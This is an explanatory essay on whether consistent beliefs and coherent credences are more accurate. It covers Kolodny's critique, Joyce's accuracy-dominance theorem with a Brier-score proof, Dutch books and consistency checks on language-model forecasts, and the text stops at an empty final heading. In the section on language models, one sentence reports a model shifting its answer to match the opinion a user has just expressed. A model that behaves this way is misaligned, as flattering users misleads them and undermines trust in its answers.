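# Does coherence make beliefs more accurate? Kolodny, accuracy dominance and consistency checks on language models

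## Beliefs, probabilities and how their accuracy is scored

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, includes rules about how one person's beliefs should fit together. One rule forbids believing two things that contradict each other. Another requires someone who is 70% sure that it will rain to be 30% sure that it will not. People who break these rules seem to be making a mistake, but it is far from obvious that the mistake makes their beliefs less accurate. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that consistency does not give a person a larger share of true beliefs. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, published a proof in 1998 that for any set of probabilities that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that is more accurate however the world turns out, at least on a wide class of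 accuracy measures.

Computer scientists have since met the same question in testing language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They compare a model's answers with each other, sometimes because nobody knows the right ones, and want to know what they can infer from a mismatch. Kolodny and Joyce mean different things by "belief" and "accuracy", so the terms need defining first.

### Full belief and credence

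To have a *full belief* in a proposition (a claim that is either true or false) is to take it to be true, without degrees. "I think I switched off the gas" reports a full belief. A person who believes neither a proposition nor its negation suspends judgment on it. A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" reports a credence. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), which surveys attempts to derive rules for belief from the value of being accurate. Philosophers dispute how full beliefs and credences relate, including whether being 70% sure that the gas is off amounts to believing it.

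### Consistency and coherence

A set of full beliefs is *consistent* if all of them can be true together. Someone who believes both that it will rain tomorrow and that it will not has inconsistent beliefs. Inconsistency can be harder to notice in larger sets. Suppose a man believes that his appointment is on Monday or Tuesday, that it is not on Monday, and that it is not on Tuesday. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot.

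In this literature, a *possible world* is an assignment of true or false to every proposition under discussion that logic allows. It need not settle anything else. If the only proposition is that it will rain tomorrow, there are two possible worlds, one where it rains and one where it doesn't. Adding the proposition that it will be windy makes four. Logical ties between propositions rule out some combinations. "George Eliot wrote more than six novels" and "George Eliot wrote more than five" allow only three worlds, because the first cannot be true while the second is false. A set of beliefs is consistent, meaning that the beliefs can be true together, when there is at least one possible world in which all of them are true.

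Credences can go wrong in a similar way. A woman who is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and 60% sure that it will not has contradicted nothing outright, yet there is plainly something the matter with her numbers. *Coherence* is the property of credences, or of any stated probabilities, that obey the probability laws. For a finite set of events there are three of these:

- No event has a probability below zero: $P(A) \ge 0$.
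- An event that happens in every possible world has probability one: $P(A) = 1$.
- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities: $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$.

The woman's probability for "rain or no rain" should be 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 by the third law but 1 by the second, so she cannot satisfy both. The laws also imply that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and that A is no more probable than B if A cannot be true without B. A reader who is more confident that Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five is therefore incoherent.

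Coherence can be pictured more concretely as a total weight of 1 spread over the possible worlds, with no negative weights. The probability of each event is the combined weight of the worlds in which it happens, and credences are coherent exactly when some spread of weight yields them. This picture is useful because people and models usually state probabilities for only a few of the events they could have been asked about. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. No spread of weight yields all three numbers, because the first two add up to only 0.7833.

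Full coherence is a demanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* points out that a coherent person has to be certain of every logical truth, including those nobody has yet proved. But a person can be coherent and still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar observe that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150% is perfectly coherent, and will almost certainly be wrong. Consistent full beliefs can likewise all be false.

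Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the modern theory of credences in the 1920s and 1930s, understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* leaves open whether they were right, which is a good reason to use "inconsistent" only for beliefs that cannot all be true and "incoherent" only for credences that break the laws of probability.

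Philosophers also use "coherence" in a different sense, to mean that beliefs support one another. On the coherence theory of justification, this mutual support is what justifies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates it with a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. Any two of these claims together make the third more likely. Three unrelated claims could be just as consistent without supporting each other. Whether mutual support makes beliefs more likely to be true is a separate question from the one Kolodny and Joyce disagree about. Olsson (2001) argued in *Why Coherence Is Not Truth Conducive* that it does not, because a few vague and unconnected beliefs can be nearly certain, while a large, tightly connected body of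 specific theory almost surely contains an error.

### Three ways to score accuracy

The simplest score for full beliefs is the *proportion of true beliefs*, which is the number of true beliefs someone holds divided by their total number of beliefs. A person with ten beliefs, eight of them true, scores 0.8. Someone whose only belief is true scores a perfect 1, which is odd if knowing a lot matters.

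A points score avoids this problem. Each true belief earns R points, each false belief loses W points, and suspending judgment earns nothing, with R and W both positive. If R = 1 and W = 2, the person with ten beliefs, eight true and two false, gets 8 − 4 = 4 points and now outscores the person with one true belief, who gets 1. If W rises to 4, the first person's total falls to 8 − 8 = 0, and the second person is ahead again. The choice of R and W can reflect different attitudes to risk, since some people mind a false belief much more than they value a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links this choice to William James, who argued in "The Will to Believe" that wanting to believe truths and wanting to avoid errors are different aims.

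Neither score can handle credences, since a credence of 0.6 is not simply true or false. The *Brier score* can. For each proposition, take the difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Square the difference, then average over all the propositions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and they range from 0, for certainty in the right answer every time, to 1, for certainty in the wrong answer every time. Philosophers often write the score as a sum, sometimes with a minus sign so that higher is better. Neither choice changes which credences score better on a fixed list of propositions.

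The rain example shows how the score behaves:

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Coherent? | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | No | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.81 |

On a dry day, the incoherent pair in the first row scores much better than either of the coherent pairs at the bottom. Becoming coherent therefore does not guarantee a better score on a given day, because the score depends on which coherent credences one adopts. But the second row scores better than the first in both worlds. This is called *accuracy dominance*. One set of beliefs or credences dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible world. The margin here is only a hundredth of a point, but it is the same in both worlds, and Joyce's theorem extends the result to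 every incoherent set of credences.

The choice of score matters a good deal to arguments of this sort, and the Brier score has a property that many others lack. Suppose someone's credence in rain is $p$, and she uses it to work out what score she should expect from stating some number $x$. With probability $p$ it rains and the squared error is $(1-x)^2$; with probability $1-p$ it stays dry and the squared error is $x^2$. Her expected score is

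$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not involve $x$, so the expected score is lowest at $x = p$. She therefore expects a worse score if she states any number other than her credence. Scores with this property are called *strictly proper*. Under such a score, anyone who calculates expected accuracy from their own coherent credences will find that those credences do better than any alternative.

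The plain distance between credence and outcome, unlike its square, lacks this property. Under that score, someone with a credence of 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 if she states 0.6 but only 0.40 if she states 1, so she has a reason to pretend to be certain or to convince herself that she is. Accuracy arguments now most commonly assume strictly proper scores, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*.

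### Dutch books

An older test of credences is whether they allow a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that loses them money whatever happens. Suppose the woman who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for another worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If her credences had been 40% and 40%, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her instead. De Finetti proved that stated probabilities for a finite set of events allow a Dutch book if and only if they are incoherent.

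The size of the guaranteed gain can then measure how incoherent the probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar call it the *arbitrage profit*, the largest gain per unit staked that a Dutch book can guarantee. For the woman's credences it is 0.10, because a bookmaker who splits a one-dollar stake into two tickets, each paying $0.50 if it wins, collects $0.60 for them and pays out $0.50. For the three stock probabilities it is about 0.011, and for coherent probabilities it is zero.

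The threat of losing these hypothetical bets is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that reversing the sides of the same bets would guarantee her a gain. Accuracy dominance doesn't depend on betting. If it shows that something is wrong with incoherent credences, the fault lies in how they relate to the truth.

### Why the question arises for language models

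A person who says on Monday that it will rain on Friday, and on Tuesday that it will not, can usually remember the first answer and reconsider. A language model that answers two users in separate sessions often has no access to its other answer. Andrews and Sarkar mimic this in their main experiment by putting each question to the model in an independent session. Training does little to make the answers consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the standard training methods score a model's output on each input independently, so they don't penalize conflicts between related answers. One of their examples is a model whose answer shifts with the opinion the user has just expressed, though each reply may look sensible when read alone.

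Often nobody can check a model's answers directly. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and some predictions can never be checked. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicts that he will reoffend, nobody will find out whether he would have. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed comparing a model's answers with one another instead. They had in mind future systems whose decisions may be better than any human judge's. A *consistency check* asks a model logically related or equivalent questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right, without knowing which ones are. In one of their examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts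 is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

Such checks still find inconsistencies in newer models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models short sets of records, such as reports on a claim from sources with known track records. In separate calls, he asked each model how likely the claim was, how likely a given source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if that source was careful and if it was careless. By the probability laws, the first answer should equal the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by how likely the source is to be careful or careless. On items of this general form, GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent of the seven, was off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent, was off by the equivalent of about nine points for probabilities near one half.

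All these checks apply to what a model states. A person's stated credence normally reports a state of mind, and Kolodny and Joyce both write about thinkers who have such states. It is uncertain whether a language model's statements also report states of mind. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses and leave open whether those responses correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

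## Kolodny's case that consistency does not bring more true beliefs

Kolodny came to the subject through the broader question in the title of his 2005 paper, "Why Be Rational?" Philosophers commonly distinguish two ways of being rational. A person is *substantively* rational if she responds well to her reasons, for example by believing what her evidence supports. She is *structurally* rational if her attitudes fit together, whether or not she has good reasons for any of them. Worsnip, in *Coherence*, lists some attitudes that don't fit together: believing p while believing not-p, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or intending to do something while intending not to take a step that one thinks necessary for it. Anyone can see the clash without knowing what p or A stands for. Kolodny calls the absence of such clashes "formal coherence". His phrase covers intentions as well as beliefs, but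 only the consistency of beliefs matters here.

Kolodny asks whether we have any reason to follow the requirement to have consistent beliefs. The question may sound odd, since "irrational" is already a criticism, but Worsnip's comparison with Victorian etiquette in *What is (in)coherence?* helps explain it. Victorian etiquette had real requirements, and a person could be right or wrong about what they were, but that alone gives nobody a reason to follow them.

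Kolodny's answer became more radical over time. In 2005 he allowed that some structural requirements exist but denied that anyone has a reason to comply with them as such, apart from whatever else compliance might bring. In "How Does Coherence Matter?" (2007) he explored the conjecture that there are no requirements of formal coherence at all, and tried to explain why people think there are. In "Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?" (2008) he called the idea that there are such requirements the "Myth of Formal Coherence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "Notes to Structural Rationality", however, he accepts structural requirements against akrasia, which in the case of belief means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't support it.

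### The argument

For beliefs, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For someone deciding what to believe, what ultimately matters is what is likely to be true, given the evidence.
2. A consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false, or entirely improbable on the evidence.
3. So making one's beliefs consistent does not in itself make them more likely to be true.
4. So someone deciding what to believe has no reason to make her beliefs consistent as such.

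The second premise is easy to accept. A man can believe, without contradicting himself, that the Moon is a hologram, that the Apollo astronauts were actors and that pumps on the seabed cause the tides.

The step from the second premise to the third is less secure. Wearing a seat belt doesn't guarantee survival but does make it more likely, and consistency might help in the same way. Kolodny therefore needs a stronger claim, and he writes that being formally coherent "may as soon lead one away from, as toward," what is true.

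A simple count shows why this might be so. Suppose that for each of three unrelated propositions, a person must believe either the proposition or its negation. The eight possible sets of beliefs are all consistent. One set contains three true beliefs, three contain two, three contain one, and one contains none, so the average is one and a half out of three. Someone who believed all three propositions and all three negations would also be right exactly half the time. A person who picks a consistent set at random therefore does no better, on average, than someone who contradicts himself about everything. Real people don't pick their beliefs at random, but if they do better than half, it is because they have evidence and use it, as they should according to the first premise.

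### Likely truth and the proportion of true beliefs

Kolodny's argument is usually presented as being about how many of a person's beliefs are true. Daoust (2020), in *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*, reports it as the claim that satisfying consistency does not guarantee "a better ratio of true to false beliefs". The ratio is Daoust's wording, and the passage he quotes from "How Does Coherence Matter?" is only about what is likely to be true "given what there is to go on".

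A belief can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A doctor who diagnoses flu on excellent evidence, when the patient has something much rarer, meets the standard in Kolodny's first premise but forms a false belief. Daoust makes the same point with a proposition that is very likely on the evidence but false. Believing it maximizes expected accuracy, while disbelieving it maximizes actual accuracy.

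Daoust thinks the choice matters little, because he finds Kolodny's objection "malleable". If people ought to maximise expected accuracy, Kolodny can point to a consistent believer in the most improbable things. If they ought to maximise total accuracy or improve their ratio of true to false beliefs, he can point to someone whose beliefs are consistent and all false. The claim about proportions is thus a fair extension of Kolodny's view, even if he doesn't put it that way. But all these versions depend on the second premise, so they share the weakness noted above. They show that a consistent person can score badly, but not that becoming consistent brings no improvement. Showing that requires comparing the same person before and after they become consistent.

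### Scoring one contradiction

Suppose someone believes both p and not-p, and has no other beliefs. Her proportion of true beliefs depends on what she does next:

| Beliefs held | Consistent? | Proportion true if p is true | Proportion true if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and not-p | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| p only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| not-p only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | Yes | undefined | undefined |

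While she holds both beliefs, exactly one of them is true. Dropping one makes her either entirely right or entirely wrong, and a wish to be consistent gives her no guidance about which to drop. If she tosses a coin, her expected proportion is still one half. If instead she keeps p, and the probability of p on her evidence is $q$, her expected proportion is $q$, and the expected change is

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

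With $q = 0.7$, she gains 0.2 by keeping p and loses 0.2 by keeping not-p, although both choices make her consistent. The sign and size of the change depend entirely on the evidence.

The same holds for inconsistent sets with more than two members. The man in the earlier example believes that his appointment is on Monday or Tuesday, that it isn't on Monday and that it isn't on Tuesday. Suppose it is on Monday, so that two of his three beliefs are true. If he gives up "not Monday", all his remaining beliefs are true, but if he gives up either of the others, only half are. Two of the three ways of becoming consistent therefore lower the proportion of his beliefs that are true. The average proportion over all three is two-thirds, the same as before he gave up any belief.

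Kolodny's case is less clear if the person gives up both halves of a contradiction, because this can raise the proportion of her beliefs that are true, which seems to favor consistency. Suppose she has $n$ other beliefs, of which $t$ are true. With the contradiction, the proportion is $(t+1)/(n+2)$. Without it, the proportion is $t/n$, which is higher whenever more than half of her other beliefs are true. If six of eight others are true, the proportion rises from 0.70 to 0.75. She can be sure of some gain without finding out whether p is true, as long as she is right that most of her other beliefs are true.

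This result gives only weak support to consistency, for two reasons. First, dropping a contradictory pair raises the proportion of true beliefs only because one of the pair is true, while more than half of the person's other beliefs are. She could expect the same gain from dropping two unrelated guesses, each as likely to be false as true. Second, if most of her other beliefs are false, dropping the pair lowers the proportion. If only two of the other eight are true, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The result therefore can't be used to defend consistency in general, since people who are mostly wrong would raise their proportion of true beliefs by adding contradictions. If a false belief loses more points than a true one gains, dropping a contradictory pair always improves the score, and the dominance arguments for consistent belief start from a score of that kind.

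### Why contradictions still look bad

If consistency doesn't matter as such, Kolodny has to explain why almost everyone treats a contradiction as a mistake. His explanation is that a contradiction is a reliable sign of a different mistake, which is believing something without sufficient support. Evidence that makes p 70% likely makes not-p 30% likely. As long as belief requires more than 50% support, p and not-p can't both have enough, and neither does when the evidence is evenly balanced. So anyone who believes both believes at least one of them without sufficient support.

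On this account, people who follow their evidence avoid contradicting themselves without having to try. Consistent people could therefore have more true beliefs on average than inconsistent people, because attention to evidence would produce both consistency and true beliefs. A survey that found this correlation would not refute Kolodny. To count against him, it would have to show that people who removed contradictions without looking at their evidence again also ended up with more true beliefs.

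In *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, Williams calls this a "debunking" view of logical norms and describes how Kolodny explains why they seem to have force. To the person herself, there always seems to be a reason to be rational. If she thinks she should believe only what she knows, and notices that she believes something she doesn't think she knows, she will feel pressure to drop that belief. Her concern for knowledge is enough to explain the pressure, without any further rule about how her beliefs should fit together.

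The explanation works for a direct contradiction but not for every inconsistent set of beliefs. If the man's appointment is equally likely to be on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, each of his three beliefs has a probability of two-thirds. If that is enough for belief, his evidence supports all three, though they can't all be true. Lotteries and long books raise the same problem on a larger scale. Rosa, in *Coherence and Knowability*, doubts that evidence explains what is wrong with some akratic beliefs either, and proposes that the trouble with clashing attitudes is that nobody could know all of them to be true. Akrasia is less of a difficulty for Kolodny, who accepts a separate requirement against it. The appointment case is harder for him. He can say that nothing is wrong with the man's beliefs, but then he can't also say that inconsistency always reveals an unsupported belief.

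### The charge of fetishism

Kolodny also doubts that consistency could be worth having for its own sake. In a passage Williams quotes, Kolodny calls it "psychic tidiness" and says it would be "outlandish" to set it alongside ends such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge. Williams paraphrases this as a complaint about a "mere fetish for a certain patterning of mental states".

The charge works against anyone who thinks consistency is valuable for its own sake, but few people need to think that. An accountant has good reason to want balanced accounts, even though nobody thinks they rank with friendship. Williams treats Kolodny's remark as a challenge to derive the value of consistency from something people already value, and he looks for a way to do so in Joyce's work on accuracy. Williams notes that Kolodny discusses Joyce only very briefly.

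Another argument is that if people always had a reason to be rational, they could create reasons for belief simply by misjudging their evidence. Suppose a man believes, on no grounds at all, that his evidence shows his neighbour to be a spy. On a *narrow-scope* reading, rationality requires him to believe that she is a spy. On a *wide-scope* reading, it requires him only to avoid the mismatch, which he could do by abandoning his view of the evidence. If the narrow reading is right and he always has a reason to do what rationality requires, his misjudgement gives him a reason to believe that she is a spy. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. *State or Process Requirements?* (Kolodny, 2007) argues that some requirements on how people revise their attitudes are narrow in scope, and that reasons to conform to them would therefore lead to implausible bootstrapping.

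This is a problem for the general thesis that everyone has reason to be rational, but less so for consistency, where the wide reading is the natural one. A person can escape a contradiction by dropping either belief, and Worsnip reports that most theorists take structural requirements to be neutral about which attitude should be dropped. That neutrality protects consistency from the bootstrapping argument, but it is also why becoming consistent does not change the expected proportion of true beliefs.

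### Broome and Worsnip

The philosopher John Broome thinks that people ought to be consistent, but not because consistency brings them truth or knowledge. As Daoust describes the view, when we say that someone with false and unreasonable beliefs is at least consistent, we seem to credit her with meeting a separate obligation. Williams reads Broome as defending a generic norm, like the rule that one ought not to jump off cliffs. That rule holds even though jumping may be right when a bear is close behind.

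Broome has not found an argument for this that satisfies him. Even on the earlier question of what rationality requires, he says he is "forced to appeal largely to our intuitions" (quoted in Worsnip). Kolodny explains those intuitions differently, so a fair test needs a case in which the evidence is equally bad on both sides.

Suppose Ruth and Omar both believe that their flight leaves from Terminal 2, which is 90% likely on the evidence they share. Ruth also believes that it will leave early, which is 10% likely. Omar also believes that it does not leave from Terminal 2, which is 10% likely. Each has one well-supported belief and one unsupported belief, so the expected proportion of true beliefs is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 for both people. Their accuracy differs only in that Ruth might have two true beliefs or none, while Omar is certain to have exactly one.

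Many people will feel that Omar has gone wrong in a way that Ruth has not. On Kolodny's account there is no such difference, and Williams points out that this is deliberate. On the debunking view, a consistent person whose beliefs don't fit the evidence is no better off than a grossly inconsistent one. If the feeling is sound, Broome is right that rationality involves more than following the evidence. But the extra element can't be a higher share of true beliefs, because Ruth and Omar can expect the same share. So Broome's reply may defend an obligation to be consistent without refuting the claim that consistency brings no more true beliefs.

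Worsnip offers an account of what Omar's extra fault might be. He says that a set of attitudes clashes if part of what it is to have them is to be disposed to give up at least one under "full transparency", which means knowing and consciously acknowledging that one has them all. In his example, someone intends to tell a friend that her partner is cheating, and knows that the only way to do so is to phone the friend today. If this person says they have no intention of phoning, we naturally hear it as a joke, because they don't seem really to intend to tell the friend. Similarly, Omar can hold both of his beliefs as long as he doesn't think of them together. If he said aloud that the flight leaves from Terminal 2 and also that it doesn't, we would wonder whether he believed either.

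If Worsnip is right, clashing is a distinctive psychological condition, and Kolodny's later conjecture that there are no requirements of formal coherence looks too strong. But Worsnip takes no firm position in that paper on whether anyone has a reason to avoid clashing. He also leaves open whether every inconsistent set involves a clash, and in *Coherence* he reports that philosophers disagree about whether inconsistent beliefs are always irrational. For example, the man with the appointment might calmly admit to all three of his beliefs if he thought each was merely probable.

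Worsnip takes up the question of reasons in *Making Space for the Normativity of Coherence* (2022). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the central difficulty is that coherence doesn't seem to enter people's reasoning when they work out what to believe. They think about the weather or the timetable instead. This difficulty is very close to Kolodny's first premise, but Worsnip offers an account on which coherence still matters.

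Other recent accounts of what a clash is do little to settle whether coherence brings more true beliefs. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) defines coherent attitudes, roughly, as those that could all fit the world together, which for beliefs is just consistency. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, object that most theories miss the difference between attitudes that support one another and attitudes that are merely unrelated. They may well be right, but mutual support requires more than consistency, and Olsson's argument that it doesn't make beliefs more likely to be true would still need an answer.

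### Contradictions as a prompt to look again

The most practical reply to Kolodny is that people who notice a contradiction tend to recheck their evidence, which tends to improve their beliefs. A woman who finds the same meeting in her diary for both Tuesday and Thursday will probably look for the invitation. If her review leads her to keep the true belief with probability $r$, the expected proportion of her beliefs about the meeting's day that are true rises from one half to $r$, which might be close to 1 if she finds the invitation.

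Computer simulations suggest that reacting to a loss of coherence can sometimes make beliefs more accurate. The philosophers Trpin and Justin simulated agents who update their beliefs on evidence with varying amounts of noise and bias. Some agents treated a drop in coherence as a warning of error, even when they couldn't tell where the error was. This could help when the evidence was noisy, but it tended to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased. A likely reason is that when most reports err in the same direction, an accurate report doesn't fit with the rest, so these agents discount it. Coherence in these simulations comes in degrees, so the results apply to outright contradictions only by analogy.

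Anyone who gives this reply must concede most of what Kolodny says. The contradiction helps the woman only if she looks for the invitation. If she just crosses out one of the two entries, she becomes consistent but no more likely to arrive on the right day. Kolodny can accept this, since on his account a contradiction shows that at least one belief lacks support, which is a good reason to check.

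Still, the reply brings out something that Kolodny's argument can obscure: a habit of noticing contradictions may be well worth having, even for someone who cares only about truth. People can't review everything they believe, and contradictions are among the few errors they can detect without new information. But the habit can't replace evidence. If the woman has lost the invitation and has no other way of finding out the day, her chance of keeping the true entry is still one half, whether she crosses out Tuesday or Thursday.

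## The case that incoherent probabilities are needlessly inaccurate

People have more room to correct credences than full beliefs, because they can adjust a credence by degrees instead of dropping a belief and hoping that it was false. The woman who gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain can move to 0.5 and 0.5, which improves her Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25 whether or not it rains. She can know this without any evidence about the weather.

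The general theorem has two halves:

- For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible world.
- For a coherent set of credences, there is no other set that is more accurate in every possible world.

Both halves hold for the Brier score and for any other continuous, strictly proper score. The argument that people ought to have coherent credences depends on both halves and on some non-mathematical premises, and most of the dispute is about those premises.

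### From de Finetti's game to Joyce's theorem

De Finetti proved the result for the Brier score while studying how to get people to reveal their credences. He and the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a game for a player who cares only about money. She receives a dollar, states a number for each of several propositions, and later pays back her Brier score in dollars. If she states 0.6 for X and 0.2 for not-X, she pays 10 cents if X is true and 50 cents if it is false. If she had stated 0.7 and 0.3, she would have paid 9 cents or 49, so her incoherence costs her a cent whether or not X is true.

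The example comes from Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). Joyce thought the game proved too little, because it gives a reason for coherence only to people who want the dollar. He wanted a reason for people who want only to be accurate, so he had to show that his score measured accuracy and couldn't choose it for convenience.

Joyce began with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guessing a number and estimating it. A guess that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten at-bats is just as wrong if he gets three as if he gets ten. An estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number, and 3.27 can be a good estimate even though nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce held that full beliefs are like guesses and credences are like estimates. A credence in X estimates X's truth-value, which is 1 if X is true and 0 if X is false.

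This rules out calibration, a popular way of scoring forecasters. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things she gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose that two of four propositions are true. Someone who gives all four a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 1 to both true ones, and 0.1 and 0 to the false ones, is slightly miscalibrated, even though all her credences are closer to the truth. Joyce concluded that calibration doesn't measure accuracy.

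In place of a single score, he set out six conditions that any measure of inaccuracy should meet:

- *Structure*: inaccuracy is never negative, changes smoothly with the credences, and grows without limit as they move further from the truth-values.
- *Extensionality*: it depends only on the credences and on which propositions are true.
- *Dominance*: moving one credence closer to the truth, and changing nothing else, always lowers it.
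- *Normality*: credences that lie equally far from the truth in two different worlds are equally inaccurate in both.
- *Weak Convexity*: if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.
- *Symmetry*: if two sets are equally inaccurate, a compromise that leans towards the first is exactly as inaccurate as one that leans equally far towards the second.

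Joyce proved the first half of the theorem for every measure that meets all six.

He avoided the more obvious argument that people should have whatever credences they expect to be most accurate, because an incoherent person may have no definite expectations. Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, whose credence is 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain. The same person has credence 0.1 in rain with Theresa May as prime minister, 0.1 in rain without her, 0.5 in dry weather with her and 0.3 in dry weather without her. The first two credences favor taking the umbrella, but the other four add up to only 0.2 for rain. Dominance arguments avoid this problem because they compare the options in each world separately, without weighting the worlds.

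### A proof for the Brier score

The proof is geometrical. Write a person's credences in $n$ propositions as a list $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ and treat it as a point in space. Each possible world is also a point, $v$, with 1 for each true proposition and 0 for each false one. The Brier score of $c$ in world $v$ is the squared distance between the two points divided by $n$:

$$\text{Brier}(c, v) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert v - c\rVert^2$$

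Credences are coherent when they can be produced by assigning probabilities to the worlds, so the coherent points are exactly the weighted averages of the worlds. For rain and no rain, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent points form the straight line between them. With more worlds, they form a triangle or a solid with flat faces. The set is always *convex*, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

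Now take an incoherent $c$ and let $c^*$ be its projection, the coherent point nearest to it. Pick any world $v$. Since both $c^*$ and $v$ belong to the convex set, so does every point $c^* + t(v - c^*)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. None of these points can be nearer to $c$ than $c^*$ is, so

$$\lVert c - c^*\rVert^2 - 2t\,(c - c^*)\cdot(v - c^*) + t^2\lVert v - c^*\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert c - c^*\rVert^2$$

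Cancel the first term against the right-hand side, divide by $t$, and let $t$ shrink to zero. What remains is $(c - c^*)\cdot(v - c^*) \le 0$. In other words, the directions from $c^*$ to $c$ and from $c^*$ to $v$ form at least a right angle. The squared distance from $v$ to $c$ is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, as in Pythagoras's theorem:

$$\lVert v - c\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert v - c^*\rVert^2 + \lVert c - c^*\rVert^2$$

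Dividing by $n$ gives the result:

$$\text{Brier}(c, v) - \text{Brier}(c^*, v) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - c_i^*)^2$$

The right-hand side is the mean squared distance moved. It is positive whenever $c$ is incoherent, and it doesn't depend on $v$, so the person gains at least this much in every world.

In the rain example each credence moves by 0.1, so the guaranteed gain is 0.01, which is also the actual gain. In other examples the actual gain can be larger than the guaranteed gain in some worlds. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for another that must happen if the first does. If the reader from the George Eliot example is 0.95 confident that Eliot wrote more than six novels and 0.55 confident that she wrote more than five, the reader's projection is 0.75 for both.

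| World | Score of 0.95 and 0.55 | Score of 0.75 and 0.75 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than six novels | 0.1025 | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Exactly six | 0.5525 | 0.3125 | 0.24 |
| Five or fewer | 0.6025 | 0.5625 | 0.04 |

Both credences move by 0.2, which guarantees a gain of 0.04. If Eliot wrote exactly six novels, the reader gains six times as much.

Correcting a small incoherence guarantees only a tiny gain in accuracy, because the guaranteed gain depends on the square of the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. The model whose probabilities for two ranges of stock returns didn't add up to its probability for the combined range was off by about three percentage points. Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities changes each of the three numbers by about 0.011, so the guaranteed improvement in its Brier score is about 0.00012.

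The second half of the theorem takes less work. Suppose that $c$ is coherent and $d$ is any other set of credences. Take a spread of weight that yields $c$, and use it to average the difference between their scores over the worlds. By the formula for expected squared error given earlier, the average of $\text{Brier}(d, v) - \text{Brier}(c, v)$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - c_i)^2$$

This is positive, so $d$ must score worse than $c$ in at least one world.

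### Other strictly proper scores

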